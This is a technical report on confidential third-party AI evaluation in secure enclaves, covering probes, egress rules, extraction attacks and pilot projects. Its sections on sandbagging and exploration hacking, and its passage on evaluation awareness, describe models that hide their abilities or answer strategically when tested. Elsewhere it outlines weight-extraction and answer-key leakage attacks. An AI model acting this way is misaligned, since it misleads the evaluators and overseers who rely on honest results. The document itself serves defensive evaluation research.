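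A white-box test examines the model's internal activity as well as its answers. The numbers that pass between the model's layers are called activations. An evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in the activations, such as one that accompanies lying. The evaluator can also try steering, which means adding numbers to the activations and observing how the answers change.

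One reason for such tests is that models can often recognise an evaluation. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown frontier models distinguishing tests from real use with high reliability, and that some models reason about how to respond strategically. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), itself an outside evaluator, argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this recognition, whether or not the model mentions it. They could steer a model away from treating a situation as a test and check whether its behaviour gets worse.

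*vLLM-Lens* describes a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute that adds probes and steering to the vLLM inference engine. The tool ran three lie-detection probes on GLM-5, a model with about 745 billion weights, over 371 samples in under six minutes. This test ran outside an enclave, on five machines with four H100s each. Being able to probe large models matters because *vLLM-Lens* cites 2026 research that found GLM-5 gaming evaluations but did not find this in smaller models.

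Exporting the raw activations would be impractical as well as risky. A model with 80 layers and 6,000 two-byte numbers per layer produces almost a megabyte for each token. An 8,000-token answer produces 7.7 gigabytes, and 10,000 such answers produce 77 terabytes. A probe reduces each answer to a single number. Birch should therefore send its labelled examples into the enclave and train the probe there. The probe should stay in the enclave because its weights, like the activations, contain information about Alder's model.

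### What Pour Demain and Tinfoil measured

Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, tried white-box testing inside an enclave with software from Tinfoil, a confidential-computing company. It ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs with *vLLM-Lens* attached. Tinfoil's account of the work, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), reports that confidential mode added 33% to 38% to the running time.

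Most of this came from how the tool runs the model. *vLLM-Lens* attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy the activations as each layer finishes. Replaying a CUDA graph would skip the hooks because it doesn't run any Python. The tool therefore turns CUDA graphs off, and the processor has to launch each kernel separately.

The testers also ran vLLM with the graphs off and no hooks to separate the two causes. The times below come from a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name.

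| Configuration | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA graphs on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| CUDA graphs off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not reported |
| CUDA graphs off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Turning off the graphs raised the added time by 22 percentage points, and the hooks raised it by another 5. The upper figure of 38% seems to be for the unnamed model, since the only result for GLM-5.1 with hooks is 33.4%.

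These percentages understate the extra time a planner has to allow, because switching off the graphs slows the model even without an enclave. In confidential mode, the unnamed model took 4.4 times as long with hooks as in its ordinary configuration. At that ratio, a 12-hour run would take more than two days. The sensible response is to run the full test with graphs on and attach the hooks only for a smaller sample of questions. McCann-Sayles and Verma also suggest switching the graphs off only for the layers that have hooks, but nobody had built this when they wrote.

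The test shows that white-box tools can run inside an enclave on a very large model. It is weaker evidence of secrecy, because GLM-5.1's weights are public. The links between the H200s were also unencrypted, so a host able to tap them could read the activations the test is supposed to protect.

### The glass-box architecture

An evaluator who can attach any Python code to a model can also copy its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a "glass-box" architecture that restricts what the evaluator's code can do. It has three parts:

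- **Confidential hardware** holds the model and attests to the software.
- **An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface** gives the evaluator signals for analysis without revealing the raw weights.
- **A governed export pipeline** checks everything that leaves, in order to limit how much of the model an evaluator could reconstruct.

Pour Demain's own design, for example, permits four operations: capturing activations, steering, examining which of a model's specialised parts (its "experts") handle each token, and calculating input gradients, which show how each part of the prompt affects the output. The published version of *vLLM-Lens* works only with the main stream of activations between layers, so the last two operations would need additional code.

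A similar interface already exists for open models. *NNsight and NDIF* describes a service in which a researcher writes an experiment, a library turns it into a graph of operations, and the service runs the graph on a model it hosts. An enclave could check such a graph against an allow-list before running it. But this service also gives researchers the model's parameters. An interface for secret models would have to block that access and also restrict gradients, because gradients can reveal parameters. In the model $y = wx$, for example, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the secret weight $w$.

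The ICML paper describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so developers who reject one might accept another. The choice of host matters more for these tests than for question-and-answer tests. If the evaluator hosts the test, it controls the machine while its own code reads the model's activations, and a weakness in either the hardware or the interface could expose the weights. Developers will probably first accept white-box tests on their own premises, where the evaluator will need its own staff and seals.

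Much of the design has not been built. The paper considers the confidential hardware ready for production, which is too optimistic if the host can open the machine. It says that the instrumentation layer still needs to be implemented and tested, and proposes a pilot facility with a limited scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented.

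### Finding a broken harness without looking inside

Suppose Alder's model answers 31 of Birch's 200 questions correctly. The model may be weak, or the harness may be broken. On an ordinary machine, Birch's engineers would find out which within minutes by reading a few answers. In the enclave they can't see the answers, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that an enclave also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces.

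A wrong chat template is a typical fault. The template adds the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its answer should begin. With the wrong markers, a model may continue the question instead of answering it. The output is still fluent text, so the program reports no error, but the score drops. Other common faults are answers cut off at a length limit, tools that don't respond, and a grader written for a different answer format.

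White-box tests can also fail without an obvious error. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that when a model runs on several GPUs, a carelessly written hook may capture only part of the activations, or several copies of the same ones. A probe will still return a number when given these faulty activations.

Birch can include control tasks with known results. None of them is secret, so the plan can let the full answers leave the enclave.

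| Control task | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|
| Repeat a random string exactly | Wrong tokenizer or chat template |
| Answer ten very easy questions | Damaged weights, or the wrong number format |
| Copy out a long text | Length limit too low |
| Create a file in the sandbox and read it back | Tools not connected |
| Grade 50 answers that people have already graded | Faulty grader |
| Steer the model by adding only zeros | Faulty hooks, if the answers change |
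| Learn a meaningless code word through fine-tuning | Training that has no effect |

The code word also guards against a dishonest developer. Alder's hidden inference code could ignore the new adapter and keep using the original weights, and Birch would then conclude that fine-tuning had brought out no further ability. If the model can't produce the code word afterwards, the adapter isn't in use.

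Birch should also run a known open model in the same enclave, through the same harness and grader. Birch first runs that model on an ordinary machine that it controls, with the same questions and settings, and saves the answers. The program in the enclave then compares the two sets of answers question by question and reports how many grades differ. A few will differ because of rounding, but 40 out of 200 would point to a fault. This comparison doesn't cover Alder's weights, template or inference code. If Alder's model is already on sale, Birch can check those by putting public questions to the model in the enclave and comparing its score with that of Alder's public service.

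Alder's code might recognise the control tasks and handle only those properly, so Birch should make them similar to the real questions and mix them in. The harness can also count empty answers, refusals, answers that reached the length limit and failed tool calls. Exact counts could leak information, so the referee program can compare them with limits in the plan and report only "valid" or "invalid". With a limit of 2%, for example, five empty answers out of 200 would make the test invalid, and the two companies would return to their mock versions to find the fault.

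### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model that passes every control may still be sandbagging, or hiding its ability. Its developer may have trained it to do so, or it may do so on its own if it recognises the test.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch models that deliberately underperform. A red team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Two performed worse unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team received the five models without knowing which was which, along with a weaker model it knew was honest.

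In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and probe activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones as underperforming. Probing worked better than reading the answers, but the odd habits caused false alarms. In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It found the underperforming model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

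Fine-tuning was much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full ability of every underperforming model. The demonstration had to come from the same kind of test; training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, didn't work. Detection was difficult because the demonstrations sometimes improved the honest models too.

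Removal may be enough for a test like Birch's, because Birch wants to know whether Alder's model can reach 120 and doesn't have to prove that anyone was hiding anything. Birch can run the test before and after fine-tuning the model on a few demonstrations and use the higher score. It can also fine-tune the known open model on the same demonstrations and compare the gains, to judge how much the demonstrations taught Alder's model and how much they brought out ability it already had.

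Birch should not rely on reinforcement learning alone for this. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times and the training program strengthens whatever earned the better scores. If the model never makes a good attempt, all the scores are equal and the program has nothing to strengthen. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to hold back in this way, and the models' abilities stayed hidden through reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly recovered the abilities. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could also detect the behaviour, as could adding random noise to the weights. Birch could run the monitors or the noise test inside the enclave and release only a verdict.

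Both teams built their models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform without having been built to do so. Their tests also had clear correct answers, and they took the demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. An evaluator testing the strongest available model has no stronger model to supply them. Human experts can write demonstrations for many tasks, but not for an ability that no person has.

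## Deciding which results may leave the enclave

Whichever tests Birch runs, the enclave has to output some result, and even a perfect enclave leaks any information its program is written to output. Alder and Birch therefore need an egress rule, an agreed limit on what data may leave, in what form and to whom.

Results can reveal each party's secrets to the other. Full answers show Birch how Alder's model reasons and writes. If Alder receives the same answers, it learns much of Birch's test, because an answer usually repeats part of the question. Scores by category show Birch where the model is weak and show Alder which subjects Birch considers worth testing. The rule should therefore specify who may receive each output.

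### How much each output can carry

An output with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. A score from 0 to 1,000 carries at most $\log_2 1{,}001 \approx 10$ bits. If the model instead writes 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, choosing every token from a vocabulary of 128,000, the answers carry up to

$$1{,}000 \times 500 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 8.5 \text{ million bits}.$$

The table ranks the possible outputs of such a test by how much they reveal. The last three rows assume two-byte numbers and a model with 500 billion weights, 80 layers and 6,000 activations per layer.

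| Output | Upper limit | What Birch could learn about the model | What Alder could learn about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether it reaches the threshold | Almost nothing |
| One score | 10 bits | Overall ability | Overall difficulty |
| Scores in ten equal categories | 67 bits | Strengths and weaknesses | Subjects covered |
| Full answers | 8.5 million bits (1 MB) | Enough to help train a copy | Much of the questions |
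| All token probabilities | 128 GB | Also the weights of the last layer | Much of the questions |
| All activations | 480 GB | How the model works inside, and perhaps more weights | Often the questions themselves |
| Gradients for every weight | 1,000 TB | The most direct evidence about the weights | Often the questions themselves |

These limits hold even if one side hides code in the enclave to leak as much as possible. For example, that code could leak at most a millionth of a model with 1 terabyte of weights through full answers.

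But the number of bits doesn't show how useful an output is to a competitor. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a copy can agree with the original on a test set without having the same weights. Making such a copy may take very little data.

### Training a copy from answers

A rival that wants to copy the secret model can usually start from an open model that can already handle language, mathematics and programming, then use the secret model's answers to train it only in what it lacks.

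*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how much different outputs help someone copy a model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained copies, starting from the original open model. Copies that saw only the highest-ranked token scores for the problems recovered 12% of the improvement, and copies that saw the scores for every token recovered 56%. Copies trained on the fine-tuned model's written solutions recovered 96%, which puts their accuracy at about 43%.

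The written solutions contained far fewer bits than the full scores but were much more useful, because they showed how to solve a problem step by step, while the scores covered only the text of the problems. The copies also began from the same model as the original, an advantage Birch would lack.

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples can be enough to improve a model. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, each paired with a Google model's reasoning and answer. Together with a method that lengthened the open model's reasoning, this raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 27% to 57%.

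*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) explains that a model's reasoning is a far denser source of training material than its final answer, because the reasoning shows how the model reached that answer. Alder should therefore keep the reasoning inside the enclave even when it lets final answers out. If Birch needs the reasoning, for instance to check whether the model recognised the test, a grader in the enclave can read it and report a label.

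Developers also try to make answers less useful for training, but *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says these defences are at an early stage. Researchers have mostly tested them against an attacker who asks each question only once. An enclave also cannot control what happens to answers after their release. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft on protecting model information, says that anyone allowed to collect ordinary answers could still train on them. Alder's real protections are a cap on the number of answers and a contract that forbids Birch to train on them.

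### Recovering weights from probabilities and activations

Token probabilities can expose some of a model's weights. The model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose a tiny model has two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, and three logits, $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Anyone who sees enough outputs will notice that the third logit always equals the sum of the first two, and can conclude that the model has a width of two. The same pattern reveals the layer's weights, except for the choice of coordinates.

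*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method on commercial models. For under $20, it recovered the entire last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage. It also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000.

OpenAI's API showed only five token probabilities at a time, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used this setting to push four new tokens at a time into the visible five. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

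Exporting all token probabilities would make the attack easy. For a model with a width of 6,000, Birch would need slightly more than 6,000 sets of probabilities, and the test in the table would supply 500,000. Birch would gain 768 million weights, or about 0.15% of the model.

Later attacks need less from the API or recover more of the model. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) extracted the last layer of a small model without seeing any probabilities. They changed the biases, watched which token the model chose, and used tiny rounding effects to work out the logits. As a defence, they propose subtracting the largest logit before adding any bias. For most evaluations, it is simpler not to let the evaluator set biases.

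In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete layer with just over a million weights from its output vectors. Even when the layer ran with 16-bit numbers, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. The layer was artificial, and the researchers knew its architecture and could feed it any numbers they liked. An evaluator who can steer a model and export its raw activations has similar access to a real layer.

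The attack took at least 0.26 queries per weight. At that rate, a layer with 6 billion weights would need about 1.6 billion queries, so a cap on queries is a strong defence. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights, and neither of these newer attacks comes close to recovering a complete model.

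Bucknall and colleagues note that probabilities give evaluators a more precise result from fewer runs, and that some standard measures require them. One is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability a model gave an answer and the outcome, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong. But the enclave can calculate the Brier score itself and release only that number.

### How repeated runs expose single questions

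Rajore and colleagues write a model's accuracy on $t$ questions as

$$\frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_t}{t},$$

where each $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The protocol allows only one run because dropping a question would reveal its $z$: if the total falls from 612 to 611 without question 417, the model had answered it correctly. Two evaluators with overlapping tests could make the same subtraction by comparing their results.

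The developer can learn the answer key by comparing scores between runs. Alder's hidden code could answer "yes" to question 417 in one run and "no" in the next, and leave every other answer unchanged. The run with the higher score gave the right answer.

Alder can also learn about many questions at once. Suppose Alder's code answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random in each of 400 runs, using random numbers that Alder can reproduce. Alder then reverses the answers from every run that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote on each question. The resulting answers would score about 69%, even though the model had no ability in the subject.

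### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a result can reveal about any single question. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two tests that differ in one question, and let $M$ be the program that calculates and releases the result. $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

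$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

In other words, changing one question can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

The usual way to achieve this for an average is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the largest effect one question can have, divided by $\varepsilon$. One question out of 1,000 can change the accuracy by at most 0.001, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the scale is

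$$\frac{1/1{,}000}{1} = 0.001,$$

or 0.1 percentage points. The noise stays within 0.3 points 95% of the time. This is a small price, because an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 questions already has a margin of error of about 3 points from the choice of questions.

The protection weakens with every run because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that the model answered a certain question correctly. One result with $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise that to 73% at most. Ten such results have a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, which can raise it to as much as 99.995%. To keep the total at 1 over ten runs, each run can use an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.1, and the noise scale rises to one percentage point.

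The public referee program should add the noise, so that neither side's hidden code can predict or remove it. If someone requests the same result twice, the program should return the saved value, because fresh noise each time would let them average the noise out. Differential privacy protects individual test questions, but it doesn't hide the test's subject or the model's overall ability, which the score is supposed to reveal.

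### The Ladder method

For tests that a developer will repeat many times, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015. It reports a new score only if it beats the best reported score by at least an agreed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of the step. With a step of 5 percentage points, four runs might look like this:

| Run | Actual score | Reported score |
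|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 2 | 63.9% | 60% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 60% |
| 4 | 66.2% | 65% |

The Ladder would defeat Alder's majority vote. Random answers score close to 50%, and only about one run in 1,000 would reach 55%, so the Ladder would report the same number for almost every run. Over 400 runs, exact scores could carry almost 4,000 bits, but the Ladder's reports could carry at most 113.

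The Ladder suits a public leaderboard, or an evaluator trying many prompts to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability. It is unsuitable for checking whether an update has made a model less safe, because it never reports a lower score.

### Length, timing and error messages

The host can see the size and timing of every message that leaves the enclave, even if it can't read them. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues studied encrypted messages from AI assistants that sent their answers token by token. They used the sizes of the messages to infer the topic of 55% of answers and reconstruct 29%.

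These signals can carry more information than the score itself, which is 10 bits. If the host can see the length of each answer, from 0 to 500 tokens, then 1,000 answers leak up to 9,000 bits. If the host can see the second in which a run ends, a run that can last up to 12 hours leaks up to 15 bits. Alder's hidden code could send Alder a message by slowing down the run.

The enclave hides the length of its results by collecting them all and padding them with meaningless data until the encrypted file reaches a fixed size, such as 1 kilobyte for a verdict or 4 megabytes for 1,000 answers. It should never send answers one at a time.

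*A fixed schedule* keeps the release time from revealing how long the test took. If the two companies book the server for 24 hours, the enclave can release its file exactly at the end, even if the test took only 11. This wastes some server time, but far less than making every answer take equally long. If the test hasn't finished by then, the enclave sends a file of the same size marked "invalid". The schedule doesn't hide activity inside the machine, so the parties still need to reserve the whole server.

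Error messages must also come from a fixed list. An ordinary error message may reveal part of a question or how much memory the model tried to use. McCann-Sayles and Verma warn that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs them can be highly sensitive. If the list has eight numbered errors, each message reveals at most 3 bits.

### Two model egress rules

The low-stakes rule below is for a friendly audit that uses 1,000 replaceable questions to test a model already on sale. The high-stakes rule is for Alder and Birch.

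| | Low-stakes test | High-stakes test |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides receive | The score, and scores for categories of at least 50 questions | "Reached", "not reached" or "invalid" |
| Only the evaluator receives | 100 final answers, chosen at random, without reasoning | Nothing more |
| Probabilities, activations and gradients | Agreed summaries, such as a Brier score | Nothing |
| Repeated runs | Ten, with noise and a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each released score | One, with two restarts after crashes |
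| Errors | Eight numbered codes | "Invalid" only |
| Size and time | Padded file, released when the run ends | Padded file, released at a fixed time |
| Use of the results | No training on the answers | No training, and no publication except under the plan |

Categories have a minimum size because a perfect score in a category of three questions reveals that the model got all three right. The 100 answers let the evaluator check the grading and look for faults in the harness. These answers can carry up to 850,000 bits of information, which is acceptable only because anyone can already buy answers from the same model.

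The high-stakes rule allows less than 2 bits per completed test, but Birch won't know whether Alder's model narrowly reached the threshold or answered every question correctly. If that difference matters, the companies can agree on a second threshold, which adds less than half a bit.

### Who should learn of a dangerous result

Suppose Alder's model reaches the threshold for computer attacks. Under the high-stakes rule, only Alder and Birch know, and both may have reasons to keep quiet. Alder wants to sell the model, and Birch may have a similar model.

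One argument for secrecy is that thieves learn from an announcement which model is worth stealing, and rivals learn that the ability is within reach. A delay also gives the developer time to add safeguards, as security researchers usually give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Developers may refuse voluntary tests if every bad result becomes public immediately.

But the people who would suffer from an attack are not party to the contract. If the developer can veto publication, the public will see mostly favourable results. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, and links outside assessment to transparency and accountability. An evaluation provides little of either if its worst results don't reach anyone who can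 act on them.

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the details than for the verdict. The questions, the answers and the methods that brought out the ability could help an attacker, but a verdict of "reached" is a single bit, so the companies can treat the two separately. The enclave could send a fuller report to a government institute that both companies accept. The institute could then ask for safeguards before the developer releases the model. The verdict could become public after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

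The enclave must send the institute an encrypted file after every test, because if it sent one only when the result was dangerous, anyone who saw the file being sent would learn the result. The files should all be the same size and contain this report if the model reached the threshold, or meaningless data if it did not. The companies should also delay good results as long as bad ones. If they normally announce a pass at once, anyone who sees a test in the public log but no announcement will suspect a failure.

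Two rival states may not agree on any institute, since each would expect the other's institute to pass the details to its intelligence service. They could release only the verdict to both governments and leave the details in the enclave, which destroys them when the evaluation ends. This keeps the dangerous material from spreading, but the developer then has to find out for itself what its model did.

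The parties should write their choice into the plan before the test, when neither knows whether disclosure will hurt its own model or the other's.

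## What the demonstration projects did and what they left unprotected

No published project has followed every step described so far. The three that come closest are a 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a 2025 prototype called Attestable Audits, and the 2026 pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The first two used only public models and public questions. The Gemini pilot used a confidential model and confidential questions, but Google owned the model, hosted the machine and ran the services that verified it.

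### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined had already tried its software, PySyft, on an easier problem. In 2023, outside researchers used it to study the video platform Dailymotion without seeing the company's data. Only Dailymotion had a secret to protect, so no enclave was necessary. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers found that the platform's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

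In principle, the 2024 trial had a second secret to protect. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, call it the first practical test they know of in which two organisations used H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, instead of one of its own models. The UK institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, instead of a confidential test. Because the model and the data were both public, a complete failure of the enclave would not have exposed either side's confidential material.

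The enclave was a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. Each organisation ran its own server, which held its files and mock versions of them. A researcher wrote the test code using the mocks, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The two servers then sent the real files to the enclave, which returned the result only to the researcher and shut down.

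Microsoft hosted the machine, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but in the trial neither Anthropic nor the institute did. Microsoft at least owned neither the model nor the questions. Had the trial used a real Anthropic model, the parties would also have had to consider Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

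Even with everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, went to moving the files, running the model and returning the result. Beers and Toner give a compatible but much less precise figure, saying that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the files were in the enclave.

These times are of little use for planning a real test. A run with GPT-2 and five rows of data is almost no help in estimating the time a large model would need, and the 28 minutes exclude anything that happened before the call. Trask and colleagues list the time each organisation needed for internal approvals as one of their measures of success, but they don't report it. For an unreleased model, those approvals could easily take longer than the test.

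The trial also ran into several practical obstacles:

- **Firewalls.** The two servers and the enclave could connect only after staff had changed firewall rules to admit traffic from outside, and both sides had to approve each connection.
- **Visible code.** The evaluating researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, and Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. Even with real assets, the set-up would have hidden only the weights and the questions.
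- **Too much technical detail.** Participants wanted a simple sign that the result was sound, like the lock icon that a web browser shows for a secure connection.

A former OpenMined designer describes similar difficulties in *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*. The designer interviewed AI companies, auditors and researchers between 2021 and 2023, and concluded that the main problem was organisational. Even when the enclave worked as intended, people struggled to interpret the security guarantees and to agree on how to enforce their policies. One prototype the designer made was a shared screen where both sides could read the purpose and conditions of a proposed test, discuss it and vote.

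A lock icon would be fine for a friendly audit, once specialists have checked the system behind it. It could be dangerous for rivals, because it would hide the details their engineers most need to check, such as the firmware version and the list of approved chips.

Better software also can't make a developer agree to a test. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to that point, the company that owned the system could refuse any question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

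### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge built their prototype without an outside developer or evaluator. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a public model, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

In their protocol, one enclave compresses the model if necessary, a second runs the test and publishes the signed result, and a third checks the model against that record before serving it to customers. Neither of OpenMined's pilots attempted the third step.

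The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The researchers compared it with two ordinary machines and with a GPU:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

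The paper's introduction says that inference in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The first figure is correct, since the enclave cost $5.80 and the unprotected four-core machine cost $2.61. But 21.7 is the ratio of the unprotected machine's cost to the GPU's. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of that difference comes from using a CPU. The enclave slowed the four cores by only 10%, but the researchers had to rent a machine twice as expensive to run it. At 1.84 tokens per second, the 80 million tokens in the earlier sizing example would take about 500 days, even with this much smaller model. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. Later measurements on such GPUs mostly show performance losses of a few per cent to a few tens of per cent,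 which suggests that even this estimate was pessimistic.

The same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the three CPU machines, a difference that the researchers attribute to randomness in how the model chooses its tokens. If the agreed threshold had been 50%, the model would have reached it on two machines and missed it on the third. An enclave could have validly signed any of these results. A plan for a test with a threshold should therefore fix the random seed or require the average of several runs.

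The prototype's grading code also couldn't parse some answers because of their format. Excluding them raises the enclave score from 51.4% to 57.4%, which implies that they made up about one answer in ten. The researchers could see this because nothing in their test was secret. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator might blame the model for the lower score unless the harness counted such failures.

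Amazon was both the host and the hardware vendor, roles that are usually separate. Schnabl and colleagues say that users must trust Amazon. They also count physical attackers among the threats and rely on memory encryption to stop them, but Intel and AMD do not promise that much protection for their own enclaves. The published protocols leave out protection against replayed messages and a way to replace keys, both of which they say a real system would need. The prototype is good evidence that the steps work together, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined attacker.

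### The Gemini pilot

Google announced this pilot on 27 August 2026, together with a technical paper by Trask and colleagues. AVERI tested the model first and the Singapore AI Safety Institute second.

AVERI used prompts that MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps in reserve for its AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed them before. The prompts were designed to elicit hate speech, or help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

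This is the strongest demonstration so far because Gemini's weights and parts of its code were also secret, so both sides had secrets to protect. Google's claim to be first is narrower than it may sound. Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for medical AI, had already tested encrypted medical-imaging models in the same Google enclave service.

The test ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, and AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them. According to OpenMined, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

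Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, inexpensive model that Google already sold to the public and that fits on one GPU, although Isaac and colleagues call it "frontier class". Trask and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of weights and will need groups of connected machines. OpenMined had already warned in its 2024 report that the timing of messages within such a group could leak information about the model.

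### What AVERI had to take on trust

The paper admits three gaps, and all of them mainly affect the evaluator.

The first concerns Google's inference code, part of which AVERI could neither inspect nor check against an allow-list. For that part, AVERI had to rely on Google's honesty and on whatever restrictions the surrounding software imposed. Google's model server communicated with other programs through a channel inside the machine, which kept its normal traffic off the network, but this doesn't show that hidden code couldn't open its own network connection.

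*The operating system* has the opposite problem, because people can read the source, which Google publishes, but can't reproduce the finished file. Each build takes private signing keys as an input, so anyone who compiles the source without those keys gets a different file. Google also publishes reference values, so an evaluator can confirm that the enclave started from a file Google had listed. Outsiders have validated the build process, but the evaluator still has to trust that it produced that file from the published source.

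The third and most serious gap is that Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, although the paper's protocol leaves verification to each participant. A dishonest host in Google's position could have its own service approve a false report, without needing an attack like TEE.fail to extract a key from the processor.

The usual defence of enclaves, that the host and the chip vendor would have to collude, was weak in this pilot because the host was also the developer and helped produce the evidence the evaluator relied on. The paper's claim that a cloud company could not recover the data by physically inspecting the machine's memory is too strong, given what TEE.fail had shown in 2025.

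Nothing suggests that Google cheated. It had little to gain from reading the prompts and would have been badly embarrassed if caught. The pilot also protected AVERI better than a no-logging contract would have, because an ordinary logging system could no longer copy the prompts into training data by accident, and someone at Google would have had to tamper with the system deliberately. Preventing accidental contamination was one of the pilot's main aims, and the arrangement was reasonable for that purpose, but it would not be reasonable for Birch to test Alder's model this way on Alder's own cloud.

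Verification is probably the easiest gap to close. If Google's system passes on the original reports from the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU, the evaluator can check the vendors' signatures with its own software. Replacing the proprietary code would take much longer.

### What the paper does not report

The paper doesn't report scores, running times or the number of prompts the evaluators used. OpenMined refers readers to separate posts by AVERI and MLCommons, where anyone judging the pilot could look for the missing figures.

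The paper says that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from a measurement of Gemini. It may be about right, but other teams have measured losses of 3% to 17% on the H100, depending on the model and the load, so the pilot's actual figure could be above or below 5%.

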